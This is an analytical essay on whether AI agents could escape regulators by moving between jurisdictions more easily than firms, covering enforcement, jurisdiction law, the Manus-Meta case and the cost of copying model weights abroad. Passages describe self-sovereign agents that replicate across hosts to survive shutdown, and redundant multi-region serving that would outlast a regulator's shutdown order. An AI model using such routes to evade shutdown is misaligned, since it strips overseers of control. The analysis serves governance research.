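# Whether AI agents would be more mobile across jurisdictions than firms

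## The claim, and what it means for an agent to be in a place

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks through software tools with little human direction. It might compare suppliers, write and run a program, or place an order. The law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and adds that in the United States the people and companies behind an agent are generally accountable for it. That arrangement works as long as some court can reach them. Firms have long considered local law when choosing where to register, pay tax and sometimes work, and there is a familiar fear that AI developers will do the same. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026) warns that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move their work to another. A newer question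 is whether work that agents take over from a firm's staff can change jurisdiction more easily than the staff could.

Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* makes the plainest case that AI agents would be more mobile than firms. It argues that companies can already choose fairly freely where to register, but that their headquarters, managers, shareholders and need to trade in large markets tie them to particular places. As AI agents produce more of the economy's output, a growing share of labour could "hop between datacentres", whereas human labour stays put for reasons of practicality and preference. Some industries might even have firms made up entirely of AIs, though the essay treats this as doubtful. Governments would then have to compete for such firms much as Delaware and the Caribbean tax havens compete for companies now, and the essay expects a race to the bottom wherever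 firms have that much choice.

The magazine itself qualifies the claim, using science as an example. If an AI system could form hypotheses and design experiments as well as the best researchers, that part of the work would no longer be tied to elite universities. But people would still have to carry out the experiments. Existing institutions have the specialised equipment and, at least at first, the practical know-how, and building a new laboratory elsewhere is a nuisance. Know-how may be the weakest of these ties, since an AI system could coach an untrained worker through a headset. According to the essay, once the ties loosen, firms would probably choose locations based on the available computing power, the price of electricity and the friendliness of the regulator.

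Two items on that list, computing power and electricity, are among the least mobile things in an economy. Replacing staff with software makes a firm less dependent on where its workers are but more dependent on where it can get computing power and electricity, so the argument holds only if the places with lax rules have spare computing capacity. The essay also treats different kinds of move as if they were the same. Its opening examples are companies such as Tesla that moved their registration from Delaware to Texas, which changes the company law that governs them but does not require any employees to move. When AI labour moves between data centers, the work changes location while the company's registration stays where it was.

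### Why leaving matters to a designer of incentives

An enforcer is a state or private body that can impose a loss on those who break its rules, such as a tax office or an online marketplace that can close a seller's account. A mechanism is a set of rules, with rewards and penalties, designed to make self-interested parties behave in a chosen way. Suppose an agent's owner would save $10,000 by skipping a safety test, and the fine for skipping it is $50,000. The fine deters the owner if they expect to pay it. If the owner can move the agent abroad at no cost and the enforcer can take nothing from them afterwards, the fine has no effect, and the owner will follow only the rules that benefit them even without a penalty.

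Economists model this as a participation constraint, meaning that each party will take part only if it does at least as well inside the mechanism as outside it. States have seldom had to worry much about this constraint because most people and most firms would have been much worse off outside.

After an agent leaves a jurisdiction, rewards work better than fines. Its owner has to come back for a licence, a tax credit or a place on a marketplace, and the enforcer can simply withhold it, whereas a fine requires assets to take. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) likewise argues that if the law let people sue an agent as they now sue a corporation, the agent would need assets in its own name that a court could seize. Without such assets, an agent would be as hard to punish at home as abroad.

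### Hosted, self-hosted and ownerless agents

How easily anyone can move an agent depends on what it runs on. An agent's core is a trained model, which consists of a file of numbers called weights. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference, and it requires chips, usually in a data center. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

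A hosted agent calls a model on its provider's servers and has no copy of the weights. Its owner can move the surrounding program (the part that stores files and decides when to call the model) to another country in minutes, but inference still happens wherever the provider runs the model, and the provider can close the account. A self-hosted agent runs an open-weight model on chips its owner rents or owns. No model provider can switch it off, but if the chips are rented, the company renting them out can end the lease. An ownerless agent has no identifiable person or company that owns or directs it, so nobody can be held responsible for it, but it would still need a provider's account or somebody's chips.

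Ownerless agents are still mostly hypothetical. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, one that acquires the resources to keep itself running and needs no continuing human participation. The paper sets out four levels of progress toward it. At the first level, an agent depends on a human sponsor for its accounts and computing. At the second, it pays its own bills. At the third, it also copies itself to new hosts, so closing one host no longer stops it. At the fourth, it also revises its own code and strategies as conditions change. The paper calls the full version a near-term possibility but acknowledges that none exists yet, partly because agents struggle to earn more than they cost. Even a self-sustaining agent need not be ownerless, since the person who launched it may be known and may take a share of its earnings. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and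 Rong, 2026) treats Truth Terminal as an early example. This chatbot ran a social media account and obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, is publicly known, so a court looking for someone to hold responsible could start with him.

### Five places at once

An agent can be said to be in at least five places: where the chips that run it are, where the model's provider is based, where the owner lives or has its legal seat (where a company is registered, which may differ from where it works), where the customers are, and where any harm is felt. Suppose a company registered in Singapore owns an agent that writes and posts hotel reviews. The agent uses a model from an American provider, which runs the model in an Irish data center. A Spanish hotel chain pays for the reviews, some of which are false, and a rival hotel in Morocco loses bookings.

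| Place | Country in the example | Likely ground for that state's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Ireland | Territory |
| Model provider | United States | Nationality, over the provider |
| Owner | Singapore | Nationality, over the owner |
| Customer | Spain | Territory, over the customer and its payments |
| Harm | Morocco | Effects |

Moving the inference to Norway would change only the top row. For a self-hosted agent, the provider's row matters far less, because the developer that published the weights cannot take them back. For an ownerless agent, the owner's row is blank.

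People can also scatter these places on purpose. Lawfare's *Offshore* (2023) imagines an election disinformation business in which a Bermuda holding company licenses a model from an Irish firm, runs it in a data center leased in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey, while the voters it aims to sway live in yet another place. *Offshore* compares this with merchant ships that fly the flag of Panama or Liberia to escape stricter rules, and reasons that software owners will find it easier than shipowners do, because ships are large and easy to track. The comparison holds for the legal seat but applies less to the chips, which are also large and fixed in place, and to customers, who stay where they live.

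A single row can also hold more than one country. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on identifying AI systems, points out that AIs can copy, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several running instances built on different models. One copy may run in Ireland while another runs in Brazil, and shutting down the first may not affect the work.

### A claim of authority and actual control

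Under customary international law, a state may make rules for people, property or conduct with which it has a "genuine connection". Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six recognised kinds of connection. Three of these matter most for AI agents. The most familiar is territory. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Fourth)*, the standard American summary of this law, recognises a state's authority to regulate persons, property and conduct within its borders, in a passage reproduced in H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States*. The same text recognises authority over conduct that has a substantial effect within the territory, wherever the conduct took place. The third connection is nationality, which allows a state to regulate what its nationals, including companies, do abroad.

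States can disagree about which of them a company belongs to. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, notes that many common-law countries go by the place of incorporation and many civil-law countries by the company's seat, while some states for some purposes go by who controls it. Singapore and Germany may therefore both claim a shell company in Singapore with a controlling owner in Germany.

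Effects are the ground for jurisdiction that states can stretch furthest, because anything on the internet can have effects everywhere. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo, an American company, to take steps to stop the sale of Nazi merchandise through its auction service, although the servers were in the United States and the service was aimed mainly at users there. When several states have a claim, as all five do over the hotel reviews, customary law has no rule about whose claim comes first.

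So an agent's owner can hardly move to a place where no state claims authority. That matters less than it may seem, because the authority to make a rule is separate from the authority to enforce it. The Permanent Court of International Justice made this distinction in 1927 in the *Lotus* case, after Turkey prosecuted a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas that killed eight Turks. In the judgment, which WorldCourts publishes online, the court held that a state may apply its laws at home to acts committed abroad, but that unless a rule permits it, the state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Turkey could act on its claim because the officer had sailed on to Constantinople with his ship. If he had stayed away, Turkey would have needed France's help. States sometimes refuse such help on principle. Oxman describes "blocking statutes",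 which forbid a country's nationals to cooperate in enforcing certain foreign laws.

A country can have a legal claim over data centers abroad without controlling them. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public records on 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. An estimated 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, so they calculate that roughly 76% of the total could be subject to some American legal claim (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The figure is rough because the records end in 2024, investment stands in for capacity, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. They also stress that a claim becomes control only with enforcement power, the company's cooperation and suitable agreements between governments.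 Still, an owner who moves a hosted agent from Virginia to Frankfurt may find that the same American company runs both data centers.

Ownerless agents are the hardest to fit into this scheme because they have no owner whose nationality a state could invoke. Qu and colleagues infer that rules built around locations or legal entities "may be less effective" against agents that migrate between providers and pay through networks that anyone can use without permission. Their caution is justified because, as Hu and Rong observe, even the most decentralised system runs on cables and data centers under national jurisdiction. States can therefore still base jurisdiction on territory, as well as on effects. A state would have no owner to fine, but it may still be able to switch off the machine an agent runs on if it can identify that machine.

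### The test

Whether an agent or firm can escape an enforcer by moving depends on what it would lose in the move itself, before any penalty, and on what the enforcer could still seize, block or punish afterwards.

Moving the hotel-review agent could cost its owner almost nothing. If the owner shifts the inference from Ireland to Norway, Ireland loses its control over the chips. The move doesn't affect Morocco's power, which never included the chips and consists of what it can do to the owner's money and to booking sites within its borders. Nor does it affect Spain's power to forbid the hotel chain to pay for false reviews, an order the owner can escape only by giving up the customer.

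The comparison with firms also has to be made one enforcer at a time. Even if an agent can change countries in an afternoon, it is more mobile than a firm in the sense that matters for incentives only if the enforcer it leaves has no more power over it than over a firm that left.

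## How far firms have moved, on paper and in fact

A firm can move its legal seat, the place where it books its profits, or its actual operations (staff, machines and offices). News reports that a company has "left" a place often don't distinguish between these moves, which differ greatly in how much they cost the firm and in what the old jurisdiction can still enforce against it.

### Changing the legal seat

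Roughly two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are registered in Delaware, a state of about a million residents, though few have large offices there. American courts settle a company's internal disputes, such as what its directors owe its shareholders, under the law of the state where it is registered. A company that dislikes Delaware's company law can therefore switch to another state's by registering there. SpaceX and Tesla chose Texas, and Inference Magazine lists Dropbox and the investment firm Pershing Square Capital among those choosing Nevada.

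The 2022 "ruling" to which the magazine traces these departures was an amendment by Delaware's legislature to section 266 of the state's General Corporation Law. That section covers conversion, a procedure that turns a Delaware company into a company of another state in one step. Conversion used to require the consent of every share, which no listed company could hope to get, but since August 2022 it has required only a majority of the voting shares. The amendment made leaving simpler, but the magazine is wrong that companies previously needed unanimous shareholder approval to leave. They could already do so with a majority vote, by setting up an empty subsidiary in another state and merging into it.

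To convert to a corporation of another state, the board recommends the move in a resolution, the shareholders vote, and the company files papers in both states. A listed company pays for lawyers and the vote, and shareholders who object may sue. Tesla's headquarters had been in Texas since 2021 when its shareholders approved its conversion to a Texas corporation in June 2024, and its California factory stayed in California. One benefit came in 2025, when Texas began letting listed companies require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the stock before suing directors on the company's behalf. Tesla set its threshold at 3%, which would be $30 billion of stock in a company worth $1 trillion.

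Delaware kept some power over the companies that left. Under section 266, a converted company remains liable for its earlier obligations and must agree to accept lawsuits over them in Delaware. In January 2024, a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's 2018 pay package at Tesla, then valued at about $56 billion. Tesla moved its registration to Texas that June, which changed the law for its later disputes, but the pay case stayed in Delaware. The same judge refused to reinstate the package in December 2024, and Musk got it back only when Delaware's Supreme Court reversed her a year later.

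Even so, the threat of departures influenced Delaware. Inference Magazine puts business franchise taxes at about a third of the state's revenue. In March 2025 the legislature made it harder for shareholders to challenge a company's deals with its controlling shareholder. Such challenges were one of the main complaints of companies that were leaving or considering it. The change also benefited the companies that had stayed, which were the majority.

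### Booking profits somewhere else

Multinational companies can also move profits without moving much work. A subsidiary in a low-tax country might own the group's patents and charge the other subsidiaries for using them, or it might lend those subsidiaries money at interest. Each payment reduces the profit the group reports where it makes or sells things and increases the profit it reports in the low-tax country.

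In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) used national statistics on the wages and profits of foreign-owned firms to estimate how much profit moves this way. They chose these statistics because they could trace only 17% of multinationals' global profits in 2012 through Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts. Apple, for example, made €55.3 billion in profit worldwide in 2016, but the profits that Orbis recorded for its subsidiaries added up to just €2 billion.

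The economists compared how much profit firms book for each dollar they pay in wages. Local firms in tax havens typically book 30 to 40 cents, while foreign-owned firms in Ireland book $8, at least $7.60 more. Some of that gap could reflect real differences, since foreign firms may use more machinery or do more research. They allowed for such differences and found that capital intensity could explain no more than 10% of the excess profitability. In high-tax countries the pattern reverses, and foreign-owned firms are slightly less profitable than local ones.

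The preferred estimate in "The Missing Profits of Nations" is that multinationals shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015, or about $616 billion. The paper's upper estimate is 43%. American multinationals shifted more than half of their foreign profits, and the others shifted about a quarter. A separate calculation, based on the unusually large payments that tax havens receive for services and interest, gave similar totals.

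The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, criticised an earlier version of the study for confusing tax competition between developed countries with tax evasion. It compared this to treating rich New Yorkers who move to Florida like people who hide income in the Cayman Islands. The complaint is fair about the word "haven", which covers both Ireland and Bermuda, and much profit shifting is legal. But New Yorkers who move to Florida have to live there, while the wage figures suggest that most of the profits booked in Ireland were moved there without the work that would normally produce them.

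Governments have responded by cutting taxes and changing whom they tax. The global average corporate tax rate fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018, which Tørsløv and colleagues attribute partly to competition for profits and capital. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a minimum tax that a parent company's home country can collect on profits booked in havens. If the home country collects it, booking profits in Bermuda rather than Germany saves the company much less.

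### Moving jobs and investment

Real work also responds to taxes, but only in part. Giroud and Rauh (2019), in *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity*, followed American companies with establishments in several states. The same company often had staff both in a state that changed its tax and in states that did not, so they could separate the effect of the tax from the company's general fortunes. They found that when a state's corporate tax rate rose by 1% of its level, ordinary corporations' employment and number of establishments there each fell by about 0.4% to 0.5% (an elasticity of −0.4 to −0.5).

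Suppose these companies employ 1,000 people in a state that raises its corporate tax from 5% to 5.5%. The estimate implies that they would then employ 40 to 50 fewer people there. About half of those jobs would move to other states, and the rest would be lost. Buildings and equipment responded to tax changes about a third less than employment did.

In *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?*, Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2016) estimated that firm owners bear about 40% of the cost of state corporate taxes. If firms could move freely, their owners would bear none of it, because firms would leave until the state's workers and landowners had absorbed the whole cost through lower wages and rents. Many firms earn more where they are than they could elsewhere, because of local suppliers, skilled workers or customers, so a state can tax some of that extra profit without driving them out.

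Both studies cover moves within one country, where firms need no visas for their staff and face no customs border, so moves between countries are probably harder. The studies also measure responses to fairly small tax changes, so we can't use them to estimate how many firms would leave if a government threatened to shut them down.

### Could a frontier AI company leave the United States?

The companies that train the most capable AI models have more reason than most to think about where they are based, since governments are both their customers and their potential regulators. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published in February 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the most detailed case that they are stuck. It considers a company that wants to leave to escape political pressure or strict regulation, and concludes that the president could easily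 stop the company and probably would.

An AI company that moved its headquarters from the United States to Canada but kept using American cloud providers would still be vulnerable to the US government, which could give orders to those providers. To get completely out of the government's reach, the company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including its model weights.

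Chips are the easiest of these to stop. Advanced AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on exporting sensitive goods. The rules count taking a controlled chip out of the country as an export even if the company keeps it. The president can change what the rules cover without asking Congress.

Redwood Research cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as a way to stop a company from moving its money and intellectual property abroad. The law lets the president declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad and then block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A company moving abroad would almost certainly need a foreign landlord, bank or data center, so the president could block the deals it needs to move. Breaking either set of rules can lead to prison.

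A frontier AI company couldn't leave quietly. It would need to move millions of chips from a small number of known buildings, whereas smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand. It would also have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of employees. Any bank, shipping company or cloud provider that helped would be breaking the law too.

An AI company also could not easily abandon its assets and start again. Redwood Research accepts that individual employees could probably leave with their own money. But most of the computing power they relied on would stay behind, and the government could press chip manufacturers not to supply them with new chips, because the manufacturers depend on American equipment and software. Major international banks would avoid them for fear of losing access to the United States. The employees would probably not remember enough to catch up with their former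 competitors. The exception would be a company so far ahead that it could lose its lead and still compete.

Redwood Research expects Washington to act even if a company tried to move to an allied country, noting that Washington has already pressed allies over bank secrecy, chip exports and trade with Iran. Redwood also expects a backlash if a company moved staff and data centers abroad gradually. Stopping a company from leaving would be easier than nationalising it, since the president generally needs Congress to seize private property. Because it expects Washington to intervene, Redwood thinks AI companies can't credibly threaten to leave when they object to a proposed regulation.

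The case is strongest for chips, which are heavy, countable and already under export controls. It is weaker for weights, because IEEPA has an exception for "informational materials". Two federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked parts of the Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok, and a company could argue that weights qualify because they are a file of numbers. The government could answer that the exception doesn't cover material already under certain export controls, but it might have to bring the weights under those controls first. The Supreme Court has also ruled that the president can't use IEEPA to impose tariffs. Redwood Research replies, plausibly, that tariffs are taxes, while the law was written to allow blocking transactions.

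Much also depends on whether the president wants to act. No frontier company has tried to leave, so Redwood Research has to infer the reaction from official strategies and past disputes. The current administration has been fairly relaxed about selling chips abroad. Redwood Research says this is because chip sales bring profits to American companies, whereas the departure of a leading AI company would take profits away. This reasoning seems right for a sudden move by one of the country's best-known companies, but less certain for a company that puts each new data center abroad and never announces that it is leaving.

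A small company can move with less notice than a frontier company. A ten-person company lacks most of what would draw attention to a frontier company's move, such as millions of chips, thousands of employees and heavy press coverage. If it rents computing power, it has no chips to export. The president could still use IEEPA against it, but someone would first have to notice the company and consider it worth acting against. Small AI companies do relocate. According to an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, HeyGen, which makes AI-generated video, moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles and asked its Chinese investors to sell their stakes to American ones.

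### Manus and the sale that China reversed

Manus is a better test because it moved successfully and then ran into trouble. It is a general-purpose AI agent that does tasks such as coding and market research. Crellin (2026) reports in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* that it runs on Western companies' language models. The company behind it therefore had no model of its own to move, which made it about as portable as an AI company can be.

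Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces Manus to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, which the founders set up in April 2022 and whose engineers reportedly built the early version of the agent. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed in about 2023. Manus launched in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. Osawa reported in *Startup Behind Manus AI Agent Navigates U.S.-China Tensions After Benchmark Deal* that the company's leaders were discussing a headquarters outside China around that time, apparently so that its Chinese roots would not limit its business in the United States.

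In mid-2025 the company closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. Seasia's *Manus moves HQ to Singapore, cuts jobs in China*, citing a Chinese news report, put its workforce in China at 120. More than 40 core technical employees moved, and the company laid off some of the others. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue. A young company had moved its real work to another country within months and kept growing, and Chinese authorities made no public attempt to stop it.

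On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, in a deal that press reports valued at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. An American company was buying a Singaporean one, and Meta promised that no Chinese ownership would remain. Ten days later China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules, including those on technology exports and data transfers. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, published a decision prohibiting the acquisition and ordering the parties to undo it.

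The decision gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal. Chambers suggests a likely legal basis. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investments in China made "directly or indirectly", and the security review rules apply when a foreign investor gains control of a business in a field such as key technologies. The commission described the target as the Manus "project", not as shares in a Singapore company. It may therefore have treated the early work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as parts of one process. On that reading, the Singapore registration mattered little because the technology and the team had come from China.

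In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) reads the decision in much the same way, and argues that Chinese regulators look at the substance of a business, including where people developed its technology and where its key staff and data came from. On this view, moving a headquarters abroad doesn't protect a later sale. Neither lawyer can say how much of a Chinese connection is too much, because the commission hasn't explained its decision.

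China needed more than a claim of authority to undo a deal between two foreign companies. The penalties that Zhou lists for disobeying a review decision include sanctions related to a company's credit record, which seem mild for a buyer the size of Meta, but China had other ways to apply pressure. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave the country. Chambers notes that the report described guidance, not a formal travel ban, and that the Ministry of Commerce said it knew nothing about the matter. Meta also sells a lot of advertising to Chinese companies. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much each of these mattered, but none depended on where Manus was registered.

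Meta maintained that the purchase was lawful, but it complied. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported that Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems from the start of June. Manus's early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to buy it back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta and would delete some data created while Meta owned it.

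Manus has fared reasonably well since. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that its parent company raised more than US$500 million in October, in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Its annualised revenue had reportedly reached about $500 million by June. Press reports in Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* put the company's value at $4 billion, twice what Meta had offered. Manus is still based in Singapore, and the two founders whom China had reportedly kept from travelling appeared at a product launch there in September.

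China used its power over the company when the owners tried to sell to an American buyer, months after most of the work had left China. It did not bring Manus home, but the case has pulled the company back toward the Chinese market. Manus is now hiring teams to build products for China, and in June it was reportedly considering a joint venture incorporated there, which could lead to a stock market listing in Hong Kong. By punishing the sale, China also deterred other companies from leaving, without having to block their moves directly. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that other startups founded in China dropped plans to move abroad in search of foreign investors or partners.

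The United States has also disregarded a foreign registration. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but Congress treated it as Chinese and told it to sell most of TikTok's American business or lose its American users.

### The earlier claim that the internet had no borders

People made a similar prediction about software in the 1990s. In *Law and Borders* (1996), the legal scholars David Johnson and David Post argued that the internet was breaking the link between physical location and law. A website could reach people everywhere at once, so no government had a special claim to regulate it, and if a government tried, the owner could move the site to another country. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place where users and network operators would make many of the rules themselves.

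Jack Goldsmith, also a legal scholar, replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998) that the internet consists of people in one country dealing with people in another, much as they had long done by post and telephone, and that governments had rules for that. They couldn't arrest a website operator abroad, but they could act against users, internet providers, equipment and assets within their own territory. They didn't need to stop every violation, because a rule can work well enough if breaking it becomes expensive or inconvenient. Since then states have used local companies and payment systems to enforce many rules online, which supports Goldsmith on most points. His argument is weaker where the operator has nothing in the country and the users are determined.

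James Grimmelmann's *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012) describes an attempt to put the borderless idea into practice. In 2000 the entrepreneurs behind HavenCo began hosting servers on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform about seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it an independent country. HavenCo offered customers a place to keep data out of reach of other governments' laws, though it had a few rules of its own, including a ban on spam.

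HavenCo's business failed even though no government raided the platform. It attracted only a handful of customers, many of them gambling sites. Its internet connection was slow and unreliable, and everything it needed had to come across the North Sea. Most people who wanted cheap or discreet hosting could find it on land. A court could also still fine or jail a customer in London who kept files on Sealand.

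HavenCo then fell out with the Bates family, who took control of the business. Grimmelmann argues that it failed because there was too little law. The company had rejected the authority of ordinary states but relied on Sealand's promises, and it had no independent court to turn to when Sealand's rulers changed their minds. Anyone who moves servers to a country with few rules takes a similar risk, because the government there may also face few legal limits on how it treats them.

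An AI agent's owner can register a company in Nevada or Singapore, or book profits in Bermuda, for about the same price as the owner of a trucking business. So if AI agents are more mobile than firms, it must be because their work is easier to move. To move its work, Manus had to relocate dozens of engineers and lay off others, while an agent's owner might only have to copy some files and find chips to run them on.

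## Copying a model to another country

The owner of a self-hosted agent can move it abroad in an afternoon if a suitable server is available there, but the owner of a hosted agent can move only the program around the model.

### Moving a self-hosted agent

Suppose the Singapore company with the hotel-review agent runs it on Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral AI, and wants to move it from a rented server in Ireland to one in Norway. It first needs the model's weights, which Mistral published on 29 October 2026. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that anyone can download the model and run it independently. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the licence lets users retrain the model and use it commercially, but they need a separate licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. A company that sells hotel reviews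 probably doesn't need one, but a cloud company that sells access to the model does.

The Norwegian server can download the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, so the company doesn't have to send them from Ireland. It would need to send its own version only if it had retrained the model.

The download time depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

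time in seconds = file size in bits ÷ bandwidth in bits per second

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the model's size as 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, the parameters take up 1.05 terabytes (TB), or 8.4 trillion bits, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second would transfer in 14 minutes. A compressed version uses about four bits per parameter and takes up roughly 610 gigabytes (GB).

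| Version of Large 4 | 10 Gbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per parameter (1.05 TB) | 14 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 23 hours |
| About four bits per parameter (610 GB) | 8 minutes | 1 hour 21 minutes | 14 hours |

Downloads take longer in practice than the formula gives, because the website, the network and the server's disks can each limit the speed. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, tells customers to allow one to two hours for the previous model, Mistral Large 3, which is about 675 GB. That is 0.75 to 1.5 gigabits per second, at which Large 4 would take between one and a half and just over three hours.

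The server then copies the weights from its disks into the chips' memory. If the disks can deliver 5 GB per second, this takes three and a half minutes.

Next the company restores the agent's instructions, task list and records of past work. These are mostly text. A billion characters of plain English take up about 1 GB, which a 10-gigabit connection carries in under a second. The company should pause the agent before making the final copy. Otherwise the Irish and Norwegian copies could both continue from the same point and each post the same review.

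The last step is to reconnect the agent's tools. The hotel-review agent works through accounts on booking sites, an email service and a payment company, and its program needs the keys to each. Some services accept a valid key from anywhere, but others accept connections only from approved network addresses or block an account that logs in from a new country. Restoring access can easily take longer than the download, especially if the agent's credentials or reputation depend on its old location.

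### Finding enough memory

The model can be stored on a cheap disk, but running it takes a lot of expensive memory. Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", a model made up of many subnetworks called experts. At each step it uses four of its 128 experts plus one that is always active, for a total of about 52 billion parameters, or 5% of the model. This reduces the computation but not the memory, because the next step may use different experts and the chips need to keep all of them in memory.

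Nvidia's H200 data center chip has 141 GB of memory, according to *Mistral Medium 3.5 Released*, a page from the server seller VRLA Tech. A server with eight H200s therefore has 1,128 GB. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,050 GB, which leaves 78 GB (7%) free.

The remaining memory has to hold the model's intermediate results for all the text it is working on. Longer documents and more simultaneous requests take up more of this memory. Large 4 can take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, but an eight-H200 server would probably run out of memory well before that. vLLM is a widely used program for running models, and its *inclusionAI/Ring-1T-FP8* lists a limit of 65,536 tokens for another model of about a trillion parameters on eight H200s. The much smaller Mistral Large 3 can handle up to 256,000 tokens on the same hardware, according to vLLM's *mistralai/Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512*.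 Some of that difference may come from the models' designs.

Compression reduces the hardware the model needs. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the 610 GB version needs four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips. Outside developers have shrunk the model to 302–378 GB, small enough for a desktop Mac with 512 GB of memory, but nobody has published measurements of how much performance it loses.

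Renting a server is expensive for a single agent. In January 2026 Amazon raised its price for an eight-H200 server, booked in advance for a fixed period, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions. At the higher price, it costs about $955 a day. Mistral sells access to Large 4 on its own servers for $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. An agent that reads ten tokens for every one it writes would have to read about 1.05 billion tokens and write 105 million every day before renting the server became cheaper. Mistral also charges less for repeated input, which raises the break-even point further.

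A hotel-review agent's volume would be far lower. Its owner could share a server with other owners, use a smaller model or buy access to Large 4 from a cloud company. Microsoft was the first to offer it. An agent that uses Large 4 through Microsoft is a hosted agent. But unlike a customer of a closed model, its owner can move to another licensed seller or a rented server and keep the same model.

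### Serving one model from several regions

Companies that run models already move inference between regions to save money. *SkyServe* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that runs models on spare machines, which cloud companies rent out at a steep discount but can take back at short notice. The system reduces this risk by spreading copies of a model across several regions and cloud companies and running a few more copies than it needs. When the discounted machines run out, it rents full-price ones.

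In tests, SkyServe cost 43% less on average than using only full-price machines. It also improved the median response time by a factor of 2.3 compared with the other systems tested. Distance mattered little because a message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Atlantic and back, whereas a model can take several seconds to write a long answer.

*SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a later system from the same research group, takes advantage of time zones. Companies often rent enough chips in each region to cover that region's busiest hours, which leaves many of them idle at night. SkyLB sends requests from busy regions to quieter ones. It also tries to keep related requests on the same machine, since a server that has already processed a long document doesn't have to process it again. The system cut the total cost of serving the model by 25%. Compared with existing ways of distributing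 requests, it handled 1.12 to 2.06 times as much work and responded 1.74 to 6.30 times faster.

These systems move only the requests, because each region already has a copy of the weights. An owner who keeps a second copy running abroad can therefore switch countries in far less than 14 minutes, but has to pay for a second server. The method works regardless of why a machine is lost. SkyServe treats the loss as a commercial decision by the cloud company, but an agent with copies on two companies' machines would also keep running if a regulator ordered one company to shut down its copy.

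Neither study tested an attempt to escape a regulator. The researchers had valid accounts everywhere they ran their models, and those models were much smaller than Large 4. Their savings came partly from having many regions to choose from. An owner trying to avoid a particular country's rules can't use that country's data centers, and perhaps can't use any cloud company based there, so the move could raise costs.

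### Why a hosted agent can't make this move

After a hosted agent moves to another country, its program still sends requests to the provider, which knows which account they come from and can refuse them. The provider's terms are a contract with the customer, so they apply wherever the customer's program runs.

Providers also decide which countries they will serve. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking traffic to its developer service from countries it doesn't support, including China. A customer can get around such a block by moving the program to a supported country. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, closed that route for many Chinese-owned firms. It barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the barred companies operate. A Beijing company can move its agent to Singapore and register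 a subsidiary there, but the subsidiary is still ineligible. Anthropic can apply the rule only if it knows who the owners are, and customers may hide them.

A provider can also withdraw a model for everyone. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) lists that model as deprecated from 31 October 2026 and directs customers to Large 4. An owner who has downloaded Large 3 can still keep using it indefinitely.

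### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

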